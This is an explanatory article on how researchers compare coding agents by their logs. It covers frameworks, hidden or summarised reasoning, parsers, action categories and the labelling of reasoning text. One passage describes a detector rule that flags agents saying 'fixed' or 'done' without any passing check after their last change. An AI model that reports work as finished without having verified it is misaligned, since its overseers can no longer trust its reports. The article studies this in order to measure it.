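# Comparing coding agents whose reasoning is recorded in different formats

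## What a coding agent records, and how much of its reasoning is visible

A coding agent is a large language model that works on a software project through tools. It searches, opens and edits the project's files, runs the tests, and uses the output to choose its next command, until it submits a finished change to the code. Researchers usually rank such agents by the share of tasks on which the finished change works.

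That number leaves out how the agent arrived at the change. A run may fail because the agent misread the request, edited the wrong file or missed one step in a sound plan, and an agent may pass a test by luck. Most runs leave a record, and researchers have begun to compare agents by what their records contain, but the records differ. Some hold every sentence the model generated before it acted. Others hold a short summary from the company that runs the model, or only commands and the final code. Comparing two agents' reasoning requires putting their records into one form and deciding how to interpret anything missing. In *RACE-Bench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for three agents. They sorted each agent's reasoning into five categories and scored it against a reference account, which they drew largely from the solution that the project's own developers had accepted.

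### Framework, model and configuration

A model cannot open a file by itself. It needs a framework (also called a scaffold or harness in papers), which is software that supplies the model's instructions, defines its tools, runs the commands it generates and ends the run. OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent are frameworks, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are models. One framework can run with many models.

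A configuration is a framework paired with a model. In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gathered 64,380 runs from 126 configurations and found that changing the framework while keeping the same model caused a large shift in every feature of the agents' actions that they measured. The model's settings are also part of the configuration. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) analysed 143,209 runs and found that an agent searches, edits and tests differently depending on both the framework and the reasoning effort, a setting that guides how much the model thinks before it answers. A comparison between "Claude" and "GPT" as coding agents is therefore not very informative unless the reader knows the framework and the settings.

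### An example task and its tests

Most comparisons use tasks in the style of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real requests and code changes in open-source projects. The agent receives a written request and a copy of the project from before the change. It returns a patch, a text that lists the lines to remove and add.

`tablekit` is an invented Python library that stores tables and writes them to files. A user asks for a new option, `write_csv(table, path, drop_empty=True)`, that leaves out every column containing no data. The developers' accepted solution, known as the gold patch, changes `write_csv` in `tablekit/writer.py`, adds a small function `is_empty_column` to `tablekit/columns.py` and notes the new option in `CHANGES.md`. A column full of zeros contains data, but the obvious check, `any(column)`, would drop it because Python treats zero as false. The gold patch instead uses the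 library's existing function `is_missing`, in `tablekit/values.py`, which handles zeros correctly.

Two kinds of test check whether an agent's patch works. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is applied. In the example, one such test calls `write_csv` with `drop_empty=True` on a table that has an empty column and a column of zeros. The old code crashes because the option does not exist. If an agent adds the option using `any(column)`, the code no longer crashes but still fails the test, because it also drops the column of zeros. Pass-to-pass tests pass before and after the change, and they catch patches that break existing behavior. One of them checks that `write_csv` without the new option still writes every column.

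To identify the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, Liu and colleagues added the developers' new tests to the old code and ran the suite before and after applying the gold patch. They discarded any candidate task on which no test went from failing to passing. An agent resolves a task when its patch passes all the tests in both sets, and its resolved rate is the share of tasks it resolves with one attempt at each. In RACE-Bench, the agent is given the fail-to-pass tests with the request, as a specification it can run, while the pass-to-pass tests stay hidden until the final check.

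The benchmark has 528 such tasks, all requests for new features, from the same twelve Python projects as SWE-bench. Liu and colleagues ran three agents on it, all with DeepSeek V3.2 as the model. The agents resolved 29%, 53% and 70% of the tasks. Because the model was the same, a gap of that size must come from the frameworks and their default settings, but the tests don't show where in the agents' work it arose.

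### The trajectory

The ordered record of one run is its trajectory. Ma and colleagues write it as a sequence of turns,

T = ⟨t₁, t₂, …, t_N⟩, with each turn tᵢ = ⟨θᵢ, aᵢ, oᵢ⟩,

where θᵢ is the model's reasoning, aᵢ the action (a shell command or a call to some other tool) and oᵢ the response from the environment. The run ends in one of two outcomes, resolved or failed. An early turn on the example task might consist of the reasoning "find where the library writes CSV files", the action `grep -rn "def write_csv" tablekit/`, which searches all files for that text, and the response `tablekit/writer.py:41`, the file and line where the function begins.

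The definition includes the reasoning, θᵢ, only when the framework exposes it. The framework has to run each command and pass the output back to the model, so actions and responses almost always reach the log, but reasoning may be missing. If θᵢ is blank, the model may have generated no text before it acted, or it may have generated a great deal that the provider withheld or the framework received but did not save.

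OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025) includes sample output in which the reasoning text is withheld. Asked for a joke, o4-mini produced 148 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), 128 of them for reasoning. The reasoning entry in the response contains an identifier and an empty list where a summary could appear. In a second sample, the model calls a weather tool, and the reasoning entry just before the call is also empty. Someone who read only the log would think the agent had acted without reasoning. The hidden reasoning still affects later output. When developers passed the reasoning entries back to the model on later calls, OpenAI measured an improvement of about 3% on SWE-bench with the same prompt and setup.

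Some public SWE-bench submissions contain only the final patch, with no record of the agent's turns, and Ma and colleagues left these out of their study. They found no common log format across the remaining 43 frameworks and had to write 45 separate parsers. Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* is meant to be a shared file format for new logs, but it can only hold reasoning that is available to whoever writes the log.

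### Five kinds of text that people call reasoning

In papers and logs, "reasoning" refers to texts with quite different origins, which a scorer may mistakenly treat as the same.

Native chain of thought is the text that a reasoning model generates before it answers or acts. The model learns in training to produce this text without being prompted for it. It can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, and it is where a reader would find the model's false starts. On the example task, it might contain an idea to use `any(column)`, the discovery that this would delete zeros, and a discarded plan to filter the columns somewhere else.

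A framework can also request a short thought beside each action. The mini-SWE-agent prompt, reproduced in *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025), tells the model to explain its reasoning in a section headed THOUGHT and then give exactly one command block in each response. The thought is part of the model's answer, so even a model with no native chain of thought can write one. A reasoning model writes it after working through the problem in its chain of thought. A run of mini-SWE-agent on a hosted reasoning model therefore has two layers of reasoning, and the record may show only the less detailed THOUGHT sections.

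Provider summaries are written outside the agent. At Anthropic, a different model from the one doing the task condenses the chain of thought, and the model doing the task never receives the summary. A summary can still read like raw thought. The sample summary in Google Cloud's *Thinking*, for a quadratic equation, is in the first person, describes a gut feeling that factoring will work, and includes "Bingo!" when it does. A log therefore has to record where each piece of text came from, because a later reader cannot tell from the style.

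An agent may also write down its intended steps before it begins (add the option, find out what counts as missing, update the notes), and it usually ends with a message about what it changed. OpenAI asks developers to label updates along the way, such as an announcement before a tool call, as "commentary" and the finished reply as "final_answer". The label is useful to anyone scoring reasoning because the model writes the final explanation already knowing the outcome. If that explanation says "Zeros count as data, so those columns stay", the agent may have realized this in the first minute of the run or learned it when a test failed.

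How much of all this a record contains is the agent's exposure. It ranges from the full native text, through framework thoughts or a provider's summary, down to nothing. (Whether the visible text reflects what actually led the model to its action is a separate question, and it arises at every level.)

### What the providers return

According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw chain of thought of a current Claude model. Developers can request a summary or omit the text. If they omit it, the response still contains a thinking block with an empty text field and a signature, which is an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The developer sends the signature back so that the model can continue from that reasoning. The Claude 5 models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, omit the text by default, as do Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6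 and earlier models return a summary by default. A beta option keeps the thinking blocks empty and returns only the brief progress updates that some models write between tool calls. Anthropic's example, from a coding task, has one sentence on what the model has confirmed about a bug and one on the file it will edit next.

Newer Claude models return less of their reasoning. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, an older guide, says that Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full thinking and that the Claude 4 models returned summaries. A research team that had turned thinking on in its script, and then changed only the model from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, would have stopped receiving even the summaries.

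Default runs of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.2 also both lack thinking text, but for different reasons. Opus has thinking off unless the request turns it on, so it returns no thinking block. Fable's thinking can't be turned off, but Anthropic omits the text by default. The raw responses differ because Fable's empty block comes with a signature, but the two runs look the same in a log that keeps only readable text. Fable may also skip thinking on an easy request and return no block, so a missing signature doesn't show that thinking was off.

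Asking the model to write out its reasoning in the answer does not reliably get around these limits. Anthropic warns that several recent models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, may refuse requests that try to elicit their internal reasoning in the response text. A framework prompt like mini-SWE-agent's, which asks the model to explain its reasoning process before each command, is close to such a request. Researchers who want to collect reasoning from these models through such prompts would benefit from checking how often the models refuse.

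OpenAI follows much the same policy. Its hosted models do not expose raw reasoning tokens. They return a summary only if the developer opts in, and some models require the developer's organisation to complete verification first. When OpenAI does not store the conversation, the response includes the reasoning in encrypted form for use in later calls. The number of reasoning tokens is always visible, so a researcher can learn that an agent generated, say, nine thousand reasoning tokens before it edited `writer.py`, without being able to read them.

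Opting in to reasoning summaries does not guarantee that any text is returned. In a thread on the company's developer forum, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a respondent reproduced a fault in which GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini returned empty summaries when "concise" ones were requested. Runs collected during such a fault have blank summaries that neither the agent nor anyone's policy caused.

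Google's Gemini models return only the final output by default. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an interface in which each episode of thinking appears as a separate step in the response, in order with the tool calls. Each step has an encrypted signature, which is always present, and a summary field, which the developer must enable. The summary can still be empty, for instance when the request was so simple that the model did not reason enough to summarise. Google bills for the full thoughts and reports their token count, as the other two companies do. Google Cloud notes that with thinking switched off, some Gemini 2.5 models may still include text in the style of reasoning in their ordinary output.

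Open-weight models are the exception. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model and keep all the text it generates. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI's guide to its own open-weight models, describes a response format with separate fields for a summary and the raw chain of thought, and says the raw text is there for analysis and safety research. It advises against showing that text to end users and confirms that OpenAI's hosted models do not offer it. OpenAI also says that once the model has given a final answer, the earlier chain of thought should be removed from the model's input on the next turn. A framework that saves only the messages it sends back to the model would therefore lose that reasoning.

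### Loops, pipelines and commercial tools

How much of an agent's reasoning is visible depends on the framework as well as the provider. For *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of thirteen open-source frameworks and found that seven rely mainly on a simple loop. The model picks a tool, the framework runs it and returns the output to the model, and this repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the budget runs out.

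Mini-SWE-agent is the simplest of these. Its only tool is the command line, and it only appends steps to the end of its message list. According to the project's own description, *mini swe agent*, the trajectory is therefore identical to the messages that the model receives. This record fits the triple with almost no work, since the requested thought goes into θᵢ, the command into aᵢ and its output into oᵢ.

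Agentless runs ten stages in a fixed order rather than in a loop. Each stage is a separate script that saves its results in a file for the next. The model gets one question per call and has no memory of earlier calls. On the example task, Agentless would first have the model narrow the project down to `writer.py`, then to `write_csv`, then to particular lines. It would then have the model generate candidate patches, twenty in the default setup that Rombaut examined, and choose one by majority vote. Ma and colleagues count each stage of such a pipeline as a turn, but in a loop they count each model call, so they don't compare the number of turns between the two designs. The record may contain twenty separate lines of reasoning about the same function, and the vote doesn't take that reasoning into account. Anyone studying the agent's reasoning at that stage has to decide whether to include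 the reasoning for all twenty patches or only for the one chosen.

AutoCodeRover, one of the three agents in RACE-Bench, lies between these designs. Its framework imposes separate phases, first for searching and then for writing the patch, but within a phase the model can call tools and respond to their results over many turns.

A commercial tool can expose its framework's code without exposing its model's reasoning. Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, has public source code, and Rombaut classes it as a standard loop. Anyone can check what the framework does with the text it receives, but OpenAI releases only summaries of the reasoning of the hosted models that usually drive it. Claude Code, Anthropic's counterpart, comes as a compiled program without published source, so Rombaut had to leave it out of the study. If it accesses its model on the same terms as other developers, its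 logs can contain at most a summary of the model's reasoning. Both tools do show users short announcements between commands. These fit into the reasoning slot of a trajectory, although the model wrote them to keep the user informed.

### One step in three records

Suppose three agents working on `tablekit` have each read `write_csv` and are now looking for an existing rule on missing values. All three generate the same chain of thought, run the same command and later submit the same patch. They differ only in how much of that reasoning is visible.

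| | Open-weight model, full text saved | Hosted model, summary requested | Hosted model, thinking omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | "write_csv goes through the columns one by one, so the skip belongs there. any(column) is the short check, but 0 is false in Python and a column of zeros would vanish. Zeros are data. Could filter inside the Table class instead; no, that changes every other export. The library must already define 'missing' somewhere. Find that and reuse it." | "Looking for the library's existing definition of missing values so that I can reuse it." | (empty text, encrypted signature) |
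| Action | `grep -rn "def is_missing" tablekit/` | `grep -rn "def is_missing" tablekit/` | `grep -rn "def is_missing" tablekit/` |
| Response | `tablekit/values.py:12` | `tablekit/values.py:12` | `tablekit/values.py:12` |

Suppose a scorer compares the reasoning row with three reference items: the change belongs in `write_csv`, zeros count as data, and the new code should reuse `is_missing`. An agent's recall is the share of these items that its reasoning entry covers. Recall is 3/3 for the full text, 1/3 for the summary and 0/3 for the blank. All three agents did the same thing for the same reasons, so the differences in recall reflect how much text each provider released.

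More text can also lower an agent's score. The full record mentions a filter inside the Table class, but the reference does not. A scorer that overlooks the agent's change of mind will count four items, one of them unsupported, for an over-prediction of 1/4. Neither the summary nor the blank record contains any extra items. Showing more reasoning can therefore move two scores in opposite directions, and adding a fixed bonus for hidden reasoning would not correct both.

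This case can arise in practice. On most Claude models, a developer can run the same task with or without a summary of the thinking, and Anthropic bills the thinking and feeds it back to the model the same way in both cases. One configuration can therefore produce two records that should get the same score but would get different ones.

Framework prompts have a similar effect. One of the five categories in RACE-Bench is the explanation of concepts, which for the example task would mean saying what a "missing" value is. Liu and colleagues found explicit explanations in one of AutoCodeRover's 528 runs, nine of TraeAgent's and five of mini-SWE-agent's. The same agents scored between 9.2 and 9.6 out of 10 for grasping the goal of the request, which is hard to do without understanding the terms in it. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models understand the concepts but seldom spell them out,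 which they attribute to the frameworks' prompts. If that is right, adding a line to a framework's prompt that asks for a definition of each technical term could raise an agent's score in this category several times over without changing the code it writes.

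## Converting different logs into one set of actions

Nearly every log contains the agent's actions, so actions are easier to compare than reasoning, but they still need converting. One agent might search a project by running `grep` in a shell while another calls a search tool built into its framework, and the two logs store the call and its result differently. Researchers convert the logs with parsers, which are programs that apply fixed rules to turn each log into a record in a common format.

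### Two searches with the same label

Suppose two agents working on `tablekit` both look for the function `is_missing`.

| | Agent with a shell | Agent with a search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Raw call | `grep -rn "def is_missing" tablekit/` | `search_code(query="def is_missing", path="tablekit/")` |
| Raw response | `tablekit/values.py:12` | `{"file": "/work/tablekit/values.py", "line": 12}` |
| Category | Exploration | Exploration |
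| Target | "def is_missing" in `tablekit/` | "def is_missing" in `tablekit/` |
| Effect | success | success |

The parser finds the entries that hold the model's output, its tool calls and their results, and groups them into turns. It pairs each call with its result, often using an identifier that the framework wrote into both. It then compares the command or tool name with a list of known patterns and assigns the category for the matching pattern. Finally, it extracts the action's target and reads the action's effect from the result.

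Ma and colleagues use a list of 184 patterns, 97 for the frameworks' own tools and 87 for shell commands. Under their rules, a shell `grep` and a framework's code-search tool both count as Exploration. To find errors, they search the responses for typical error text, such as a Python traceback or a failed test, and sort the errors into 15 types. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, TraceProbe, which also rewrites file paths relative to the project's folder so that the same file matches across machines.

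Giving both searches one label hides a difference in how the agents work. TraceProbe has a separate rule that flags an agent for reading or searching through the shell when its framework offers a dedicated tool. Shu and colleagues attribute this habit mainly to the framework's conventions. The rule flagged 15.0% of resolved runs and 14.9% of failed ones, so the shared label seems to lose little information, at least for telling whether a run succeeded.

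### What counts as one step

Ma and colleagues' 45 parsers cover 15 families of log format, in JSON, YAML and plain text. Each of the 500 log files they tested matched exactly one parser. They dropped the patch-only submissions, logs they could not divide into turns, and runs whose model, framework version or result they could not establish. The remaining runs come from teams that publish orderly logs, and those teams may not be typical.

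Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *CodeTracer* that fixed parsers are too brittle for run folders whose layouts vary by agent. Their tool scans the folder, looks for a suitable parser in a registry, and generates and saves a new one if none fits. It produces a record for each step with fields for the action, the response, the code changes and any test result. Adding this stage to a simpler version of the tool raised its score for locating the steps that caused a failure from about 19 to between 28 and 30 out of 100 with each of three models. A generated parser still needs checking, because one mistake in it would affect every run in that format.

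A parser also needs a definition of a step, and each of these groups chose a different one. Li and colleagues count every executed command, while Badertdinov and Golubev count tool calls. Ma and colleagues count model calls when an agent runs in a loop and stages when it runs as a pipeline. A step in TraceProbe can contain several tool calls. The log format also affects the count, since Claude Code may spread one model response over several entries, while OpenCode, an open-source agent, keeps it in one place.

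Measuring runs in steps or in tool calls can change the result of a comparison. In Shu and colleagues' data, the median Codex run had 24 steps and 41 tool calls, while the median run of OpenCode with Opus 4.6 had 17 steps and 16.5 tool calls. The median Codex run was therefore about 1.4 times as long in steps but about 2.5 times as long in tool calls.

Pipelines are harder to convert into the same set of actions. In Agentless, the model narrows down the bug's location by answering questions, so a parser that counts only the model's tool calls could miss the search entirely. Ma and colleagues avoid that problem by treating each stage as a turn, but a stage that generates twenty patches is hardly the same unit as one `grep`. They partly avoid comparing stages to commands by ranking the runs of each configuration against each other, which lets them test whether shorter runs succeed more often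 within Agentless and within OpenHands.

The order of steps can also be uncertain. Claude Code can run several tools at the same time, and Li and colleagues found that this makes its logs sensitive to ordering, unlike logs from strictly sequential frameworks. If an agent starts a test and a file read together, the parser may list either one first, depending on which was logged first.

Step counts can determine which runs enter a study. Li and colleagues removed successful runs with fewer than ten steps, reasoning that they reveal little about failure, and this filter alone cut their collection from 5,284 runs to 3,326. But some agents do much more in each step than others. On Badertdinov and Golubev's tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8 actions per run and Claude Opus 5 averaged 47.6 in the same framework. A ten-step minimum there would probably remove many more of Sol's successful runs than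 Opus's.

### Six, nine or ten categories

| | Ma and colleagues | Shu and colleagues (TraceProbe) | Badertdinov and Golubev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 64,380 | 2,500 | 143,209 |
| Finding and reading code | exploration | search, file read | exploration, search, file reading |
| Changing code | modification | file write | file mutation |
| Running tests | test | command | formal test execution |
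| Other actions | navigation, utility, unknown | command, navigate, plan, fetch, sub-agent spawn | workspace inspection, package builds, other operations, no repository operation, unknown |
| Reasoning text | kept in the turn if exposed, no category | its own action type, reason | ignored |

Using fewer categories makes it easier to add new frameworks, but it can hide important differences. An agent that runs `git diff` before it submits is checking its own work. Badertdinov and Golubev classify this as workspace inspection. Ma and colleagues put all `git` commands under utility, along with package installation, so their action shares can't show whether an agent reviewed its changes.

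Counting navigation as its own category can also distort comparisons, though less obviously. Agents that work through a shell use `cd` to move between folders, while agents with built-in tools pass a path. Suppose each makes 20 searches and 20 edits, and the shell agent also runs `cd` ten times. Exploration is then 50% of the tool agent's actions and 40% of the shell agent's, although both searched equally often. Leaving navigation out of the total would fix this case.

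Besides the category of each file action, Badertdinov and Golubev's parser records whether the target is a test file or another project file. It also distinguishes between creating, editing and deleting a file, and between opening a file and scrolling through one that is already open. Their count of an agent's actions includes malformed and rejected calls, but they calculate the share of each category only over calls that ran and that the parser recognised.

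### Recording what an action achieved

TraceProbe adds an effect label to each action, using fixed rules and no language model. A write is "survived" if it persists in the final code and "reverted" if a later write to the same file replaces it. Reading or searching a relevant file is "justified", and so is running a test or a similar check. A successful read or search anywhere else is "off-anchor". Actions outside the project's files, such as updating a plan or fetching a web page, are "recorded" if they succeed. Actions that went wrong are "failed".

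On benchmark tasks, the relevant files are those that the gold patch changes. For `tablekit`, these are `writer.py`, `columns.py` and `CHANGES.md`. If an agent opens `values.py` and learns how the library treats zeros, that action is labelled off-anchor, because the gold patch uses `is_missing` but doesn't change `values.py`, where it is defined. Reading the release notes in `CHANGES.md` counts as justified. Shu and colleagues caution that the labels describe what happened, not whether an action was correct, so a high off-anchor share does not necessarily mean wasted effort. When there is no gold patch, TraceProbe can instead infer relevance from the agent's surviving edits, imports and tests. That method would probably count `values.py` as relevant, since the new code has to import from it.

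Steps that contain only reasoning get the action type "reason" and the effect label "reasoning". Shu and colleagues leave these steps out when they report effect percentages, because reasoning neither changes files nor returns a status. Leaving them out also keeps the percentages from depending on whether an agent's log shows its reasoning. For example, if five of an agent's 20 actions are surviving edits, their share is 25%. Including 20 separate reasoning entries in the total would lower that share to 12.5%, while an identical agent with hidden reasoning would stay at 25%.

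One of TraceProbe's rules uses reasoning text. It flags a run whose final reasoning contains a word such as "fixed" or "done" when no successful check followed the last change to the source code. The rule flagged 9.5% of failed runs and 7.6% of resolved ones. An agent whose logs have no closing text can't trigger it, so a low rate might only mean that the logs lack that text.

### Commands that do several things

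Shell agents often chain commands:

`cd tablekit && sed -n '30,60p' writer.py && python -m pytest -q`

This line changes folder, prints part of a file and runs the tests. A parser that looks only at the first word would classify it as navigation. TraceProbe's rule for shell searches goes by the first word, so it would miss a `grep` that comes after a `cd`. Badertdinov and Golubev's parser keeps an ordered list of everything in the command and picks one primary operation. They calculate category shares from the primary operation but count tests from the full list, so one command can add several tests to the count.

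The middle part of the line is also easy to misread. `sed` can rewrite a file, and Ma and colleagues list it under modification, but `sed -n` with a line range only prints those lines. In Badertdinov and Golubev's data, GPT-5.5 at medium effort used `sed -n` for 87.4% of its file reads, while Claude Opus 4.6 used it for 6.9% in the same generic framework. A parser that matched on the command name alone would count most of GPT-5.5's file reads as edits, but few of Opus 4.6's.

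Agents can also edit files through a short program that they write on the spot:

```
python - << 'PY'
p = "tablekit/writer.py"
s = open(p).read()
s = s.replace("write_csv(table, path)",
              "write_csv(table, path, drop_empty=False)")
open(p, "w").write(s)
PY
```

The command here is `python`, which could also run a test or print a number. The parser has to search the program for code that writes to a file to recognise an edit. It then has to find the value of `p` to identify the file, and this becomes difficult if the program builds the path from several pieces.

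A parser that missed inline edits would undercount some agents' edits much more than others', depending on the model and the framework. Inline Python made up 72.1% of the edits that Badertdinov and Golubev's parser recognised for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 7.7% for Opus 5 in the same framework. Opus 4.7 made 92.4% of its edits with the framework's own editing tool in Claude Code, compared with 37.0% in the generic framework.

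Even when actions are labeled correctly, one action can cover much more code than another. In Badertdinov and Golubev's excerpts from a task that GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 both solved, Sol printed 800 lines of a file with one command, while Opus limited a search to its first 20 results. Sol averaged 4.6 searches and reads per run on that task and Opus averaged 25.4, but these counts don't measure how much code each model looked at.

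### How often the labels are right

Ma and colleagues compared their classifier with human labels for 500 turns from five frameworks. They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed share of matching labels and pₑ is the share that chance alone would produce. They found κ above 0.85. If chance agreement were 35%, that would mean matching labels on at least 90% of turns. They also checked a random 1% of all runs, from every configuration, against the markers in the raw logs that show where each action begins. This second check tests whether the parser finds the actions. The human labels, which test whether it categorises them correctly, come from only five of the 43 frameworks.

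Badertdinov and Golubev used language models instead of human annotators. They drew 500 actions from runs they had not used to develop the parser, and six models labelled each action without seeing the parser's output. A label became the reference if at least five of the six agreed on it.

| Field | Actions with a reference label | Parser agrees with reference |
|---|---|---|
| Primary operation | 94.0% | 82.4% |
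| All operations, in order | 87.8% | 86.0% |
| Target file role | 96.6% | 77.0% |
| Mutation type (create, edit, delete) | 98.2% | 68.8% |
| Read mode | 99.0% | 96.6% |
| Read scope (whole file or line range) | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Fields are less reliable when they depend on working out which file a command changed and how, so Badertdinov and Golubev treat their count of edits to non-test files as a rough indicator. The models' answers matched least often on the full list of operations in a command, which suggests that chained commands are ambiguous even for a careful reader.

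The parser matched the reference on all four main fields for 77.5% of actions. Its agreement on mutation type alone was lower, which would be impossible if both figures covered the same actions, so the figure for mutation type probably covers only actions that change files. The sample deliberately included many rare operations, so agreement on an ordinary run could be higher than 82.4%. But the audit left out actions on which the models disagreed, which are likely to be the hard ones. It also did not test whether the parser had missed actions altogether, and all six models could make the same mistake.

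Ma and colleagues used fewer categories, a random sample and human labels. The first two make high agreement easier to reach, so these numbers don't show that their parser is better.

In the median configuration, Ma and colleagues could not classify 0.4% of the actions. This unknown rate was at most 5% in 122 of the 132 configurations they checked, but it was 65% in one whose agent uses built-in tools. They excluded that configuration when comparing action shares but kept it when comparing resolved rates. Unknown rates were generally higher for agents with built-in tools, and excluding the affected configurations removed about 1.6% of the runs. The unknown rate does not include actions that the parser labels wrongly, such as a `sed -n` command that it counts as an edit.

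Errors concentrated in one framework distort a comparison more than the same number spread evenly. Suppose an agent makes 40 searches and reads, 10 edits and 10 test runs, so that exploration is 67% of its actions. If the parser does not recognise the tool behind 30 of the searches, exploration falls to 33% of the recognised actions, and the agent appears to edit code it has barely looked at. The median unknown rate over 132 configurations would hardly change. A comparison should therefore report unknown rates and audit results for each framework separately.

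This applies to Badertdinov and Golubev's data too. Of the 111 configurations they ran on Python tasks, 107 used the same generic framework, so an overall average could hide errors in the Codex or Claude Code logs. They did check whether missing labels affected one of their main results. Their method matches an agent's pattern of actions on one set of projects to its pattern on another, and picked the right agent 85.1% of the time. When they filtered out runs with unparsed commands at various thresholds, accuracy stayed between 83.8% and 89.0%.

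### Where log formats put reasoning

Much of this work would be unnecessary if frameworks wrote their logs in one format. *Agent Data Protocol* (Song, Ramaneti et al., 2025) proposes a common format for training data. With 13 datasets and three agent frameworks, a shared format requires 16 converters, one for each dataset and one for each framework, instead of the 39 needed to convert every dataset directly for every framework.

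The protocol has three kinds of action: tool calls, code to run, and messages. Tool calls and code each have an optional "description" field for reasoning or explanation. How often this field is filled varies by source. Among collections of software engineering runs, a thought accompanies 100% of the tool calls in one from the company Nebius, 90.1% in SWE-smith and 42.0% in SWE-Gym. By default, the protocol's quality check requires a thought with at least 80% of tool calls. This threshold suits training data, but applying it to a comparison of agents would exclude those whose providers hide their reasoning.

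Several other formats give reasoning a separate field. In Harbor's trajectory format, each agent step has separate fields for the message, reasoning, tool calls and results, and each result includes the identifier of the call it answers. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes a similar layout for sharing agent sessions. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for monitoring software, makes recording model messages optional and off by default. OpenTelemetry's Python code has a distinct message part for reasoning that the model returns, but that reasoning is recorded only if someone has turned recording on.

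The definitions of these fields don't make clear what kind of text belongs in them. NVIDIA's *Struct Atif Step*, which documents a version of Harbor's format, defines the reasoning field as "The agent's explicit internal reasoning". Neither a provider's summary nor a THOUGHT section written in response to mini-SWE-agent's prompt clearly fits that definition. One converter might put the THOUGHT section in the reasoning field, while another might leave it in the message. A scorer that read only the reasoning field could give the same run two different scores.

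Some formats merge different kinds of text on purpose. Nous Research's *Trajectory format*, for its Hermes Agent, puts a model's native thinking and the notes it was prompted to write inside the same tags. If a turn has no reasoning, the converter inserts an empty pair of tags to keep the training data consistent. Harbor's export drops empty fields by default. In both cases, a reader can't tell why the reasoning is missing.

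Harbor's format allows custom fields, so a framework could record where each piece of reasoning came from and why any is missing. The original logs are also worth keeping, because Harbor's *Loading trajectories* says that converting a log for use by another agent can lose system messages and details specific to the first agent.

### Comparing actions alone

Badertdinov and Golubev did not inspect the agents' reasoning, and they say their findings describe only observable workflows. Leaving reasoning out makes it possible to compare agents whose providers withhold it with agents whose providers publish it. The three `tablekit` agents from the earlier example would get identical action records. Parsing the whole collection took only one or two hours on an ordinary multi-core machine. Because the rules are fixed, anyone with the logs and the parser can reproduce the labels.

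The drawback of converting logs to actions is that an action rarely reveals its purpose. An agent that searches for `is_missing` may want to reuse the function or may be checking that the name is free for a function of its own, and the recorded action is the same in either case. Similarly, if one agent considers `any(column)` and rejects it without running anything, while another rejects it after testing it with a one-line command, only the second agent's log shows an extra action, although both avoided the same mistake.

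## Sorting reasoning text into shared categories

When a log includes reasoning, the text may show why the agent ran a command. To compare that text across agents, researchers sort it into categories such as planning and verification. They choose a unit of text, define the categories, have people or a model label each unit, and check whether different annotators assign the same labels.

### Choosing the unit

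Turns are the easiest unit because the log marks where each one begins and ends. But a turn can hold several kinds of reasoning. In the `tablekit` example, the agent with the full record considered two ideas, rejected both and settled on a third before it first ran `grep`. Most studies of reasoning text therefore use smaller units.

Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, split each chain of thought at blank lines, then split any piece longer than about 220 tokens at words such as "Now", "Wait" and "Then". This gives every annotator the same segments, although a blank line doesn't always mark a change of activity.

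Yin, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding*, instead use spans, which are stretches of text of any length that show one kind of reasoning. Language models decide where each span ends, which they can do badly on long texts. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that models asked to divide a whole chain of thought often returned segments that didn't match the original text or ran to more than 10,000 characters. To avoid this, the researchers split the text into paragraphs with fixed rules and had a model divide only those paragraphs.

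Any count depends heavily on the unit chosen. *SHAPE of Thinking* (2026) grouped the 7,565 sentences in 48 chains of thought into 1,598 larger units, an average of about 158 sentences or 33 units per chain.

A unit can also be a single claim, such as "zeros count as data", which a scorer can check against a reference. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) instead labels pairs of neighbouring items. If an agent plans to inspect the uses of a function and next decides to read its definition, the second thought is a follow-up. If it proposes a fix instead, the pair is a divergence. The study labelled about 14,000 pairs, including pairs of actions, from 120 runs of three agents. Labels on pairs show whether each of an agent's steps follows from the one before, which is hard to see from labels on separate steps.

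### Building a list of categories

In *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation*, Halim, Chen and colleagues (2025) built their categories from the reasoning text. They ran five open-weight models on 230 Python tasks and collected 1,150 chains of thought. Two annotators read 725 of these, attached short descriptions to passages, and grouped similar descriptions. This method, called open coding, starts without a fixed list of categories. It produced 15 actions in four phases.

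| Phase | Actions |
|---|---|
| Requirements gathering | task identification, context understanding, constraint identification |
| Solution planning | knowledge recall, control flow construction, solution comparison, ambiguity recognition |
| Implementation generation | scaffold code, complete code |
| Reflection | unit test creation, post-hoc alternative exploration, edge case identification, flaw identification, style check, self-assertion |

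Some of these actions differ only in when they happen. Weighing two approaches counts as solution comparison if the model does it before writing code, and as post-hoc alternative exploration if it does it afterwards. Annotators need written rules for such boundaries, or they will label the same sentence differently.

Yin and colleagues started with categories from earlier research, which two experienced researchers then refined. The eight resulting categories are problem understanding, solution design, implementation planning, code construction, verification and validation, knowledge retrieval, meta-reasoning (reflecting on the reasoning itself) and auxiliary statements. They applied these to 3,376 chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1-0528 and a smaller model trained on its output. The models wrote code, predicted what programs would output, fixed bugs and translated programs between languages.

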